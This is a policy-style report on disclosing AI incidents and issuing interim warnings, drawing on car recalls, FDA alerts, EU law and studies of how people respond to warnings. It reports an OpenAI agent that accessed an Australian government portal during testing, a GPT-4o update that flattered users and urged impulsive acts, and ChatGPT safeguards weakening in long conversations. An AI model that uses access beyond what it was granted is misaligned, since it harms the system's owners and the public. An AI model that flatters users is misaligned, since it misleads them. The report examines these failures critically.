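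The slowest step, contacting OpenAI for details, was also one of the simplest. OpenAI offered a briefing by email on 10 September, but Services Australia first contacted the company on 22 September, a week after the agency had confirmed the flaw, according to the Guardian. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that day. Albanese went public two days later, so the announcement came fairly quickly once officials had spoken to OpenAI.

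The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. OpenAI didn't, and Albanese disclosed it himself after a phone call with Altman. The worry is reasonable if a website is still open to attack, but it can also be about bad headlines. The two sides could have dealt with either concern by talking sooner and agreeing on a date in their first conversation.

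### How much harm the delay did

The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since made it public. Albanese called the effect on privacy "minor" but insisted that the incident was serious because something similar could do more damage elsewhere, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

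As of early October, outsiders could not verify much of this because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Before OpenAI published its fuller account, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether the event would count as a hack.

The delay mattered more for Services Australia than for the public. Only the agency could close the portal and change its passwords, and it could have done so in August. Ordinary Australians had nothing to check or switch off, so an announcement in August would probably not have protected them. They did lose the chance to hold OpenAI and the government to account while the facts were fresh. The case shows how long a report can take when nobody thinks lives depend on it, but it is a poor guide to emergencies like the dosing error, where each day of delay can kill someone.

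### What a 24-hour or 72-hour duty would have changed

If Australia had required OpenAI to report the intrusion within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and OpenAI became aware on 12 August, its email would have been due by 13 August. That was a Thursday, the same day of the week as the actual email. If the government had then handled the email as it did in September, with the weekend falling at the same point, the public would have learned of the intrusion on 27 August. A 72-hour limit would have made both dates two days later.

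| Stage | What happened | With a 24-hour duty | With a 72-hour duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 54 days | 54 days | 54 days |
| OpenAI's investigation before its first email | 29 days | 1 day | 3 days |
| Government handling until the announcement | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 97 days | 69 days | 71 days |

A duty to report within either 24 or 72 hours would have prevented most of OpenAI's four weeks of silence. The two-day difference matters little here compared with having a duty at all, though it could matter a great deal if people were dying.

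Neither limit would have shortened the detection stage. Even if everyone had acted instantly from 12 August, the public would still have waited 54 days. A reporting law could make detection slightly worse, because companies can't report what they haven't found and might decide it was safer not to search old records. A legislator who wants to shorten this stage has to require monitoring.

The time saved also depends on when the 24 hours begin, which would be as open to dispute here as it is in Europe and California. If OpenAI had counted from the end of its investigation in September, the duty would have saved almost no time. The duty would also have had to cover incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

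Shortening the government's 14 days requires separate rules. If the law had named a contact point with staff on duty at all hours, the email would not have waited 35.5 hours for someone to open it. Services Australia would also have needed a deadline for passing the news on. A 24-hour limit starting when the flaw was confirmed would not have sped up the agency's report to the Signals Directorate, which it made the same day. A 24-hour limit starting when staff first opened the email would have expired on 12 September, three days before the directorate heard and a week before the National Cyber Security Coordinator did.

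### OpenAI's apology and promises

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026) describes the hearing in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

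Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties of breaches immediately and give them regular updates. He said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, would add monitoring while it trains new models, and would support mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and that it would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner".

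OpenAI's promise of immediate notice addresses the 29 days of delay that were most clearly its fault. But the promise has no penalty attached, and OpenAI hasn't fully explained which incidents it will disclose, so it may not report the next failed break-in immediately. The company has also promised a taskforce of Australian experts from outside the company, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026.

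### The rapid review and the 2027 law

The rapid review by the prime minister's department found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. It also recommended improving the flow of information between the government's technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The third of its 18 recommendations is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, which could include an agent that misbehaves without harming anyone. Another covers ways to encourage reports of near misses, including legal protections for those who disclose them.

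The review also asks officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare case.

Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), he announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties. He also announced standards that would require frontier AI companies operating in Australia to notify the government of incidents quickly. The companies would also have to maintain security controls while they develop a model, not only after its release. If an intrusion happens during internal training, that requirement could shorten the 54 days more than the reporting duty would.

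The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Albanese did not define "rapidly" in hours in his announcement, and he did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed law.

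## What users and the public are told before a fix exists

A nurse using a faulty dosing assistant can act on a warning, unlike the Australian public in the Medicare case, but someone has to tell her what to do until the fault is fixed. The right advice depends on how much of the system the developer or the hospital can switch off, and how badly people need the rest of it.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out most of the interim measures people now discuss for AI, drawing heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and others. It lists five kinds: restricting users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing features, barring certain uses, and shutting the model down. It also suggests returning to an earlier version, though not as a separate category, both as a fallback for safety-critical customers and, in one example, as a temporary restriction on everyone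 else. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list almost unchanged.

O'Brien and his co-authors were thinking of catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, but the measures also suit a dosing error:

| Measure | For the dosing assistant | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Only hospitals where a pharmacist checks every dose keep access | The other hospitals lose a tool that may be working properly |
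| Limit how often people can use it | Each ward gets 20 proposals an hour | Staff run out during a busy shift, and each proposal is as risky as before |
| Remove a feature | The assistant stops proposing doses of blood thinners | Staff work out those doses by hand |
| Bar a use | Staff may look up guidelines with it but not set doses | Staff lose all help with dosing, and the ban fails if they ignore it |
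| Return to an earlier version | Hospitals go back to the version before the update | They lose whatever else the update improved or repaired |
| Shut down | Nobody can use the assistant | Staff do all its work by hand and make mistakes of their own |

These measures work only if the developer controls access to the model. The developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

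O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' products and, in some industries, cost lives. They want developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. They also expect companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. A hospital that has used a dosing assistant for two years may have few staff who can still work out doses quickly without it.

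If an AI feature has been doubling doses, switching it off protects future patients but doesn't help those who have already received a doubled dose. The warning therefore also has to specify which doses the hospital should recheck and from what date.

### Letters to car owners when there is no repair

American carmakers must tell owners about a safety defect even if they can't repair it yet. Once a manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists, it reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and then has 60 days to notify owners. If it has no repair by then, it must send an interim letter, and a second letter "within a reasonable time" once the repair is available.

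Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022), the manufacturer has to tell owners:

- which part is defective and how it may malfunction
- what driving or other conditions may cause the malfunction
- what precautions to take before the repair, if there are any
- whether a crash could happen without warning, or what warning signs would come first
- how and when the manufacturer will put the defect right, and whether it will charge
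- how to complain to NHTSA if a free repair doesn't happen

The manufacturer may add that some of the vehicles may not have the defect, but it must not suggest that the owner's car is free of it. AI developers should follow the same rule, because the sentence "Your hospital is probably not affected" in a notice gives a busy pharmacist a reason to stop reading.

In early 2026, Toyota sent such interim letters, titled *Important Safety Recall*, to owners of certain Camry and Corolla Cross hybrids. It told them that a bolt in the powertrain could come loose, and that the car could then lose power or catch fire. Toyota didn't know how many of the 55,400 cars had the defect. NHTSA's online form accepts only a whole number for the percentage, so Toyota entered "1" and explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V869* that "1" meant "unknown". A form for AI incidents should accept "unknown".

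Toyota had reported the defect on 16 December 2025 and notified owners by mid-February, about when the 60 days ran out. It first told dealers that a repair could be ready in the first quarter of 2026, then in the second. Repairs began on 18 June, but only for about 1,600 cars. According to Toyota's *Safety Recall 25TA15 (Remedy Notice)* (2026), the last 13,000 Camrys would wait until 15 October, eight months after the interim letter. By then the company planned to replace about one in five of the inverters, which contain the bolt.

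Owners could keep driving in the meantime. Toyota told dealers that drivers who saw a warning light and felt the car lose power should pull over and call a dealer. The company was stricter with cars it could more easily replace, asking dealers to take affected rental and loan cars out of service. Federal law barred dealers from selling affected new cars before repair.

Sixty days is too long to wait before telling owners that their parked car could catch fire. NHTSA's *Power Steering Wiring May Catch Fire* (2026) describes such a defect in more than a million Jeeps. FCA US, the manufacturer, reported it on 4 June 2026 and told dealers the next day, but didn't expect to mail letters to owners until 9 July. NHTSA issued a public warning roughly four weeks before that date, while it was still asking FCA US which parts the repair would involve.

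NHTSA's *Urgent Park Outside Warning Issued for 1 Million Jeeps* puts the most important instruction in its title. The agency also said it knew of 51 fires and one injury. FCA US's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, offered a free repair but gave the parking advice after the explanation of the fault. It introduced that advice with "Out of an abundance of caution", which makes the danger sound hypothetical even though there had already been 51 fires.

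NHTSA issued 17 recalls with advice to park outside in the first seven months of 2026, covering about 1.7 million vehicles, according to TechSpot. Advice given before a fix exists can also amount to a shutdown. FOX 35 Orlando's *Nissan recalling certain 2026 Leaf models due to battery fire risk* describes a recall in which owners were told not to charge their electric cars until Nissan had repaired them. Owners who followed that advice would soon have had no usable car. Nissan was due to send letters by 17 April and expected a fix by July.

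Carmakers can now update some cars remotely before a full repair is ready. Hyundai stopped selling certain 2026 Palisades because their power-folding seats might not detect a person in the way, a danger linked to a child's death in Ohio on 7 March. About two weeks later, it began sending an interim software update over the internet and urged owners to be extremely careful until they had it, The Washington Times (2026) reported. An AI developer would do something similar, and would still need to warn users who hadn't received the interim update.

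If a manufacturer denies the defect and challenges NHTSA's order in court, the US rules also let the agency require it to send owners a provisional notice. The notice must summarise the evidence on both sides and tell owners what precautions NHTSA recommends. An AI developer and a regulator could similarly disagree about whether a model caused a death, and users shouldn't have to wait for the judgment to learn how to protect themselves.

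### Early alerts on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical device recalls by how dangerous they are, which takes time. MedTech Dive reported that months could pass between a company contacting its customers about a problem and the agency doing so. To close this gap, the FDA began piloting "early alerts" in November 2024 (described in its *What is an Early Alert?*). It published 17 alerts for five groups of devices, including heart and general hospital equipment, then extended the scheme to all devices on 29 September 2025.

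The FDA issues an alert when it learns that a company is withdrawing or correcting a device, or changing its instructions, because of a potentially high risk. It can do this before deciding whether the company's action is legally a recall. According to Gonzalez and Walsh's *How Early is Too Early?* (2025), the test is whether the FDA is likely to put the recall in its most serious class. The alerts can appear within days of the company's own notice, according to OR Manager's *FDA accelerates medical device safety alerts to reach public within days* (2025).

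An alert covers the product, the reason for the alert, what to do, and any reported deaths or injuries. If the dosing assistant were sold in the United States, the FDA could write the whole alert from the notice the developer sent on day 5. A hospital that missed the notice, or a patient's daughter, could then find the same advice in the FDA's public database.

The law firm Covington (2025) found that the "what to do" part of the FDA's alerts seems to copy what companies tell their customers. An alert therefore helps good advice reach more people, but may also spread bad advice. The FDA issues alerts in response to something the company has done, so they are less useful if a developer knows about a fault and stays silent. Covington notes that the agency has published no detailed criteria for issuing alerts, so a hospital can't conclude much from the absence of one.

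Toyota had decided that there was a defect when it sent its letters but had no repair, while the FDA may issue an alert before it knows how serious a problem is. A developer that has heard of a few odd doses knows less than either, so it has to be more open in its notice about the possibility that nothing is wrong.

### Notices under the GDPR and NIS2

Two EU laws require some organisations to tell the people exposed to an incident, though neither was written with AI errors in mind. Article 34 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a breach of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation responsible for the data must tell them "without undue delay" and in plain language:

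- what kind of breach it was
- what the consequences are likely to be
- what the organisation has done or plans to do, including anything that could limit the harm
- whom to contact

Under Article 34 of the GDPR, an organisation doesn't need to notify people of a data breach if encryption made the data unreadable to the intruder, or if it has since removed the high risk to them. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it must make a public announcement or do something equally effective. Article 34 doesn't set a fixed number of hours or days for telling the people affected, since the GDPR's 72-hour deadline applies only to telling the regulator.

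The NIS2 directive covers the cybersecurity of organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. Article 23 requires them, where appropriate, to tell the recipients of their services about a significant incident that is likely to disrupt those services. If there is a significant cyber threat, they must tell recipients who may be exposed what those recipients can do about it, but they have to describe the threat itself only "where appropriate". Giving advice on what to do priority over a description of the threat is sensible for any early notice. After consulting the organisation, an authority can also inform the public or require the organisation to do so.

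The doubled doses probably don't fall under Article 34, which covers breaches of security. NIS2 is a closer fit because its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the integrity of data or services, even without an attacker. A hospital's lawyer could still argue that a unit error in one product is not a significant cybersecurity incident. Relying on either law to get a warning to patients would be unwise.

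### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025, and applied two interim measures within about two days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses were geared too much towards pleasing users. It flattered them, but it also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

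By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives this timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it also admits that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly "off". The company released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

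OpenAI published its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, after users had the older version back. They had little left to do, and the only step the post offered was to give ChatGPT "custom instructions" about how to behave. That is reasonable advice for future conversations, but it doesn't cover conversations people had already had. Someone who had asked that weekend whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine needed to know that a fault might have caused ChatGPT's encouragement. A useful notice would have given the dates and suggested that users reconsider any important advice they got then.

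The company was also slow to describe how serious the problem could be. In its first post, it wrote that sycophantic conversations could be uncomfortable and cause distress. In the longer post on 2 May, it added that they could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. The longer post is a good report for engineers, but most ChatGPT users needed only a paragraph of it, a few days sooner.

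OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not actively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who noticed a difference therefore had little information to explain it. Many may not have noticed, since they had no equivalent of the warning light a Toyota driver gets, and someone whose bad idea was praised may just have felt encouraged.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

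Four months later, OpenAI had to disclose a weakness that it couldn't remove by reverting to an earlier version. ChatGPT is trained to direct anyone who talks about suicide to a crisis line. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, the company said that this training can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might respond correctly at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

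OpenAI had planned to say more only after its next major update, but brought the statement forward because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The statement followed news of a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people…"*). OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", so the length of the delay is unclear.

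OpenAI was right to tell the public before the improvements were ready, and it was specific about how the safeguards could fail. But it gave users almost no advice. It didn't say how long a "long" conversation was, how often the safeguards failed, or whether starting a new conversation would restore them, and it didn't tell parents what to look for. Earlier that month OpenAI had introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, but it presented them as a way for users to stay in control of their time, so someone who saw one would not have known that the safeguards might be getting weaker.

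A short warning could have told people not to rely on ChatGPT in a crisis, especially late in a long conversation, and to contact a crisis line or someone they trust. A person in acute distress might ignore it, so it was at least as important to warn parents, friends and doctors.

One interim measure on O'Brien and colleagues' list, resetting a session after a certain number of messages, fits this weakness. Resets would disrupt the work of writers and programmers, and might suddenly end a desperate person's conversation. OpenAI could have limited resets to conversations with signs of distress and shown a crisis line at the same time. Even then it would have missed some people, since the company admitted that its automated classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

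OpenAI kept the public informed afterwards. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the next 120 days. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses. According to The Decoder, the company also put the model's reliability in longer, difficult conversations at over 95%. In May 2026 it began offering an optional feature that lets an adult choose someone for the company to notify in a crisis, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It had first raised the idea in the August statement.

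In later work on another model, OpenAI still described recognising danger that emerges gradually as "a difficult, long-term challenge". Toyota could promise a second letter when the repair was ready, but there may never be a clear date when a weakness like this is fixed. A notice that stays in place and gives the latest failure rate and the date of the last test would serve users better.

### A notice for the dosing assistant, and its correction

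While the dosing assistant's developer is still investigating four doubled doses that it can't reproduce, it could send this:

> **Possible double doses of blood thinners: check before giving.** We are sending this notice at 10:00 on Tuesday 3 March to the head pharmacist at every hospital that uses version 4.2 of the dosing assistant. The assistant may propose about twice the right dose of a blood thinner. One hospital has reported four such doses. We have not yet reproduced the problem, so we are treating it as a suspected fault. This notice concerns every patient for whom the assistant has proposed a blood thinner since Saturday 28 February. Before anyone gives a proposed dose, have a pharmacist check it against the patient's weight. Today, also recheck the doses that patients have received since Saturday. Do not stop a patient's blood thinner because of this notice alone; ask the prescriber.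 We do not know the cause, whether the problem extends to other drugs, or whether it has hurt anyone. At 09:30 we switched off the button that copies a proposed blood-thinner dose into an order. Everything else works as before. We will write again by 10:00 on Wednesday, even if we have nothing new. To report a wrong dose, call our duty desk at any hour on [number].

A pharmacist can read this notice in about a minute. The developer has chosen a narrow measure because its evidence is weak. It admits that it doesn't know whether anyone has been hurt, rather than writing that it has "no evidence" of harm. OpenAI used that kind of reassuring wording about credentials in its first email to Services Australia and later had to correct it. The notice also contains nothing that would help an attacker, though this is harder to achieve when the fault is a security flaw.

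By Friday the developer has found that the assistant was not at fault:

> **Correction, Friday 6 March, 10:00: the dosing assistant did not cause the double doses**
>
> On Tuesday 3 March we warned you that the assistant might propose double doses of blood thinners. We have now ruled out the assistant as the cause. At the hospital that reported the doses, a ward scale was sending weights in pounds to a record that uses kilograms. The assistant calculated correctly from the weights it received. We rechecked all blood-thinner proposals at other hospitals since 28 February and found no doubled doses. You can stop the extra checks, and we switched the copy button back on at 09:30. If you reduced or paused a patient's blood thinner because of our notice, you should ask the prescriber to review that decision today. The hospital has replaced the scale and is contacting patients weighed on it. We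 would send the same warning again on the same evidence. Our duty desk is still open on [number].

The request to review reduced doses may be the most important sentence in the correction, because a patient still on half a dose after a false alarm could have a stroke, partly as a result of the developer's warning. The correction also has to reach everyone who received the warning, through the same channels and with an equally clear heading. If the company edits a web page without notifying them, some hospitals will keep following advice it has withdrawn.

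### Choosing the channel

The best channel depends mainly on who can act and whether the developer knows how to reach them. For the dosing assistant, the developer should telephone the head pharmacists first and then send the written notice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep their customer records in tiers, so they can contact safety-critical customers before ordinary subscribers. Given what happened to OpenAI's email in a public inbox, the developer should ask for a reply from a named person and keep calling until it gets one.

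A message inside the product reaches the nurse when she is about to use a proposed dose. It needs only a sentence or two, such as "Check this dose against the patient's weight", with a link to the full notice. It can't reach a hospital that has already switched the assistant off, although that hospital may still have patients to recheck. It is also unsuitable for sensitive news, because a patient might read it over the nurse's shoulder.

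A status page, where a company lists current faults, is a good place for the latest version of the notice. Someone who hears a rumour can check the page, and the developer can correct the notice in minutes. But people see the page only if they look for it, and most nurses have no reason to visit a software company's website during a shift. The page should therefore supplement the calls and messages.

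The press is for people the developer can't reach any other way. NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) proposes a similar order for electronic recall notices, which would supplement letters. A manufacturer would first try to contact each owner individually, then use other electronic means to reach those it had missed. The agency bases this on the Takata airbag recalls, where direct messages seemed the most likely to reach and persuade owners. For public notices, U.S. Code's *Notification procedures* has the regulator consider the size of the risk, and the cost compared with the number of additional owners a notice may reach.

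By that test, the developer of the dosing assistant has little reason to contact the press if it has reached every hospital by phone. It should still prepare a short public statement, because a patient or nurse may contact a journalist first. If it had sold the assistant as a phone app and had no record of its users, it should post a message in the app and contact the press on the same day.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model, and only a small fraction of them can have read the company's blog. A message in the app could have reached nearly all of them the next time they opened it. The break reminders show that OpenAI can also limit a message to long conversations, where people most needed to know that the safeguards might fail.

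## Whether early warnings change what people do

A notice about the dosing assistant protects patients only if pharmacists act on it. The earlier decision rule used an invented figure of 60% for the share of deaths from a real fault that a warning would prevent. In studies that measured responses to warnings, the share of people who act ranges from almost none to nearly nine in ten, depending heavily on whether the message reaches someone who can act and how much effort acting takes.

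### Trials with owners of faulty computers

Most of the controlled evidence comes from computer security, because researchers can scan the internet for a flaw, notify some of the owners and scan again. The best-known trial followed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. The flaw and its fix became public on 7 April 2014. Researchers then collected about 4,600 email contacts for networks that still had vulnerable machines. They sent a randomly chosen half a list of their vulnerable machines on 28 April and sent the other half theirs on 7 May. Within a day of the first notices, 20.6% of the first group had started patching, compared with 10.8% of the group that had not yet been notified.

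Three later studies used similar comparisons:

- Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, sent reports about nearly 36,000 vulnerable websites and left about 9,000 others alone for a month. Most of the sites had known flaws in WordPress, which many owners update anyway. The rest had flaws of their own that the owners probably didn't know about.
- Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, studied 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without a privacy setting that the law requires.
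- Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, followed 1,688 customers of a European internet provider whose devices outsiders could use to attack others. The provider emailed some customers and did nothing about others. It put a third group in quarantine, which blocked most web browsing and showed a page explaining the problem. Which group a customer joined depended mainly on the day of the week and the number of free places, so the assignment was close to random.

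| Study and group | Acted without a notice | Acted after a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after eight days | 26.8% | 39.5% |
| Stock and colleagues, WordPress flaws | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| Stock and colleagues, flaws specific to one site | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Maass and colleagues | 9.2% | 56.6% |
| Çetin and colleagues, email only | Over half | 76% |
| Çetin and colleagues, quarantine and email | Over half | 87% |

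In the Heartbleed trial, "acted" means that the owner patched at least one machine. The high figures from Çetin and colleagues include devices that disappeared from the scans for other reasons, such as someone switching them off. A developer that reports a 76% response to its warning should therefore estimate how many customers would have acted without it.

### Reaching the right person

The WordPress notices made little difference partly because hardly anyone saw them. Of 35,832 reports, 2,064 (5.8%) reached their recipients. When an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. The internet provider had a great advantage in reaching people because its customers had given it their email addresses, whereas Maass and colleagues collected addresses by hand from each website.

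Sending warnings through an official body can cause further delay. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared direct emails with reports to national computer emergency teams, which were supposed to pass them on. Two days after the researchers sent notices about one kind of network misconfiguration, 9.8% of contacts who were sent a detailed email had acted, compared with 3.1% when the notices went through national teams and 1.4% when they went through the American team. No method got more than 18% of contacts to act within two weeks, and many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines.

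Official bodies have done better elsewhere. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a campaign that included 168 national teams and published statistics so the teams could compare their progress. By the end, owners had fixed 97.96% of vulnerable domains and 53.59% of vulnerable nameservers, though some of these repairs would probably have happened anyway. For an urgent AI fault, a developer shouldn't count on a regulator to forward its warning when it could contact the hospitals itself.

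### Detail, sender and timing

All 17 network operators who answered a survey after the Heartbleed notices already knew about the flaw. Their most common explanations for the unpatched machines were that their own scans had missed the machines or that they didn't control them directly. The notices' list of vulnerable machines was probably more useful to them than another description of the danger. Similarly, a hospital that has heard about an AI fault on the news may still need to know which version it runs and which patients to check.

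Li and colleagues found that after two days, detailed emails had led to about 50% more repairs than short ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. Translating the emails into German or Dutch seemed to make them less effective. Some recipients were surprised that an American institution had written in their language and suspected a scam.

The evidence on whether the sender matters is mixed. In the trial by Maass and colleagues, 33.9% of owners acted when computer scientists emailed them about privacy, and 76.3% did when a law research group sent a letter about legal compliance. The two messages differed in sender, channel and argument, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) notes that one study found a large effect of the sender and others only a small one. Another experiment,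 *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), found that letters worked better than emails. But a letter is too slow for a fault that may kill someone tomorrow. Phone calls are faster, but Çetin and colleagues note that they had produced disappointing results in earlier research. Those calls came from strangers, though, and a hospital would probably take a call from its own supplier more seriously.

Most of the response to a warning comes quickly. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the extra repairs happened within a few days, and a second email a month later had no measurable effect. Stock and colleagues, however, saw more people open their reports after reminders at two and four weeks. A developer should probably follow up within a day or two through a different channel, since the first message may have gone to someone who can't help.

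The general public responds less reliably than these trials might suggest. *Survey* (2014) describes a Pew Research Center poll of 1,501 American adults about three weeks after the Heartbleed news. The poll found that 39% had changed passwords or closed online accounts, but 36% of internet users hadn't heard of the problem, even though it got more publicity than most AI faults will.

When fewer people act on a warning, a mistaken one also does less harm. A hospital that never reads the notice doesn't switch to calculating doses by hand, so it avoids the errors that hand calculation introduces. If people fail to act only because they miss the message, the benefit and the harm shrink by about the same proportion, so how likely the problem must be to justify a warning hardly changes.

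### Recalls with and without a repair

Responding to a car recall takes more effort, since even a free repair usually means a trip to a dealer. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022. The major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the vehicles by their fifth quarterly report. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives a higher average, 73.4%, for recalls issued in 2024, though that figure also includes heavy vehicles and buses.

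Fewer owners get their vehicles fixed when the repair comes late. Manufacturers fixed roughly 80% of vehicles when they could announce a repair within 60 days, but only about 50% when it took a year. NHTSA counts repairs over five quarters, starting when the repair becomes available, so both groups of owners had the same amount of time to respond. It suggests that some owners who waited longer may have lost patience or interest after finding no repair available.

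This could be an argument against early letters if they make people less likely to pay attention once a repair is available. But the data can't show that, because manufacturers have to send an interim letter whenever the repair is late, so there is no comparison group of owners who waited a year without hearing anything. Recalls with delayed repairs also differ from others in ways that can affect the repair rate. For example, the enormous recalls of Takata airbags, which can explode and kill the driver, involved old cars as well as a shortage of parts. Still, NHTSA found that the delay was one of the three strongest predictors of the repair rate, along with the manufacturer and the age of the oldest car.

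The repair rate also doesn't measure the behaviour that matters most before a fix exists, such as whether the owner of a car that might catch fire parked it outside. A recall with a 50% repair rate could therefore have protected nearly everyone or hardly anyone before the fix was available.

In the Takata recalls, the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October, according to NHTSA. There was no comparison group, and that year's wider Takata campaign also included letters from state motor vehicle departments and home visits. In NHTSA's statistical analysis, a consumer advisory was not among the three strongest predictors of repair rates. However, most recalls have no such advisory, so an analysis of all recalls could easily miss its effect.

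Even strongly worded warnings don't reach everyone. CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026) reported that in February 2026 FCA US told owners not to drive about 225,000 vehicles that still had unrepaired Takata airbags. One likely reason is outdated addresses. During the 2018 campaign, one manufacturer obtained new registration data and found that 30% of its owner information had changed within a year. Child seats, tyres and other equipment have lower repair rates than cars, which NHTSA attributes mainly to the lack of comparable ownership records.

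### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Hospital staff already see many warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug-safety alerts, depending on the study.

Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, so a high override rate may mean that the software warns about combinations that are safe for the particular patient, rather than that doctors have stopped reading the alerts. This is still a problem for the dosing assistant's developer, because an urgent message inside the product will look much like the alerts that staff dismiss all day, often for good reasons.

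Blocking the order has a stronger effect. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the other group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. An AI developer that disables a function should expect similar cases and give hospitals a quick way around the block.

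### What false alarms do to the next warning

Most of the evidence on whether a false alarm weakens the next warning comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of warnings in each area that were false. After adjusting for other differences, they found that where this share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

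This is a large effect, and it is based on deaths rather than on what people told an interviewer. But the study didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways the study couldn't measure.

Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which used four surveys with 4,162 participants in the southeastern United States, found no such relationship. In both studies, people's impressions of the local false alarm rate bore little relation to the actual rate. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so people evidently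 tolerate many of them. It is unknown whether they would tolerate as many from a software company.

Even a small loss of attention can matter when the evidence of a fault is weak. In the earlier example, the developer put the chance of a real fault at one in five, and warning three days early saved an average of 0.09 lives. Suppose the same developer will later have one real fault, and that a nine-day warning about it would save a net 9 × (0.3 − 0.03) = 2.43 lives if hospitals responded as before. The first warning has a 0.8 chance of being false. Its benefit disappears if a false alarm reduces the later response by

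0.09 / (0.8 × 2.43) ≈ 5%.

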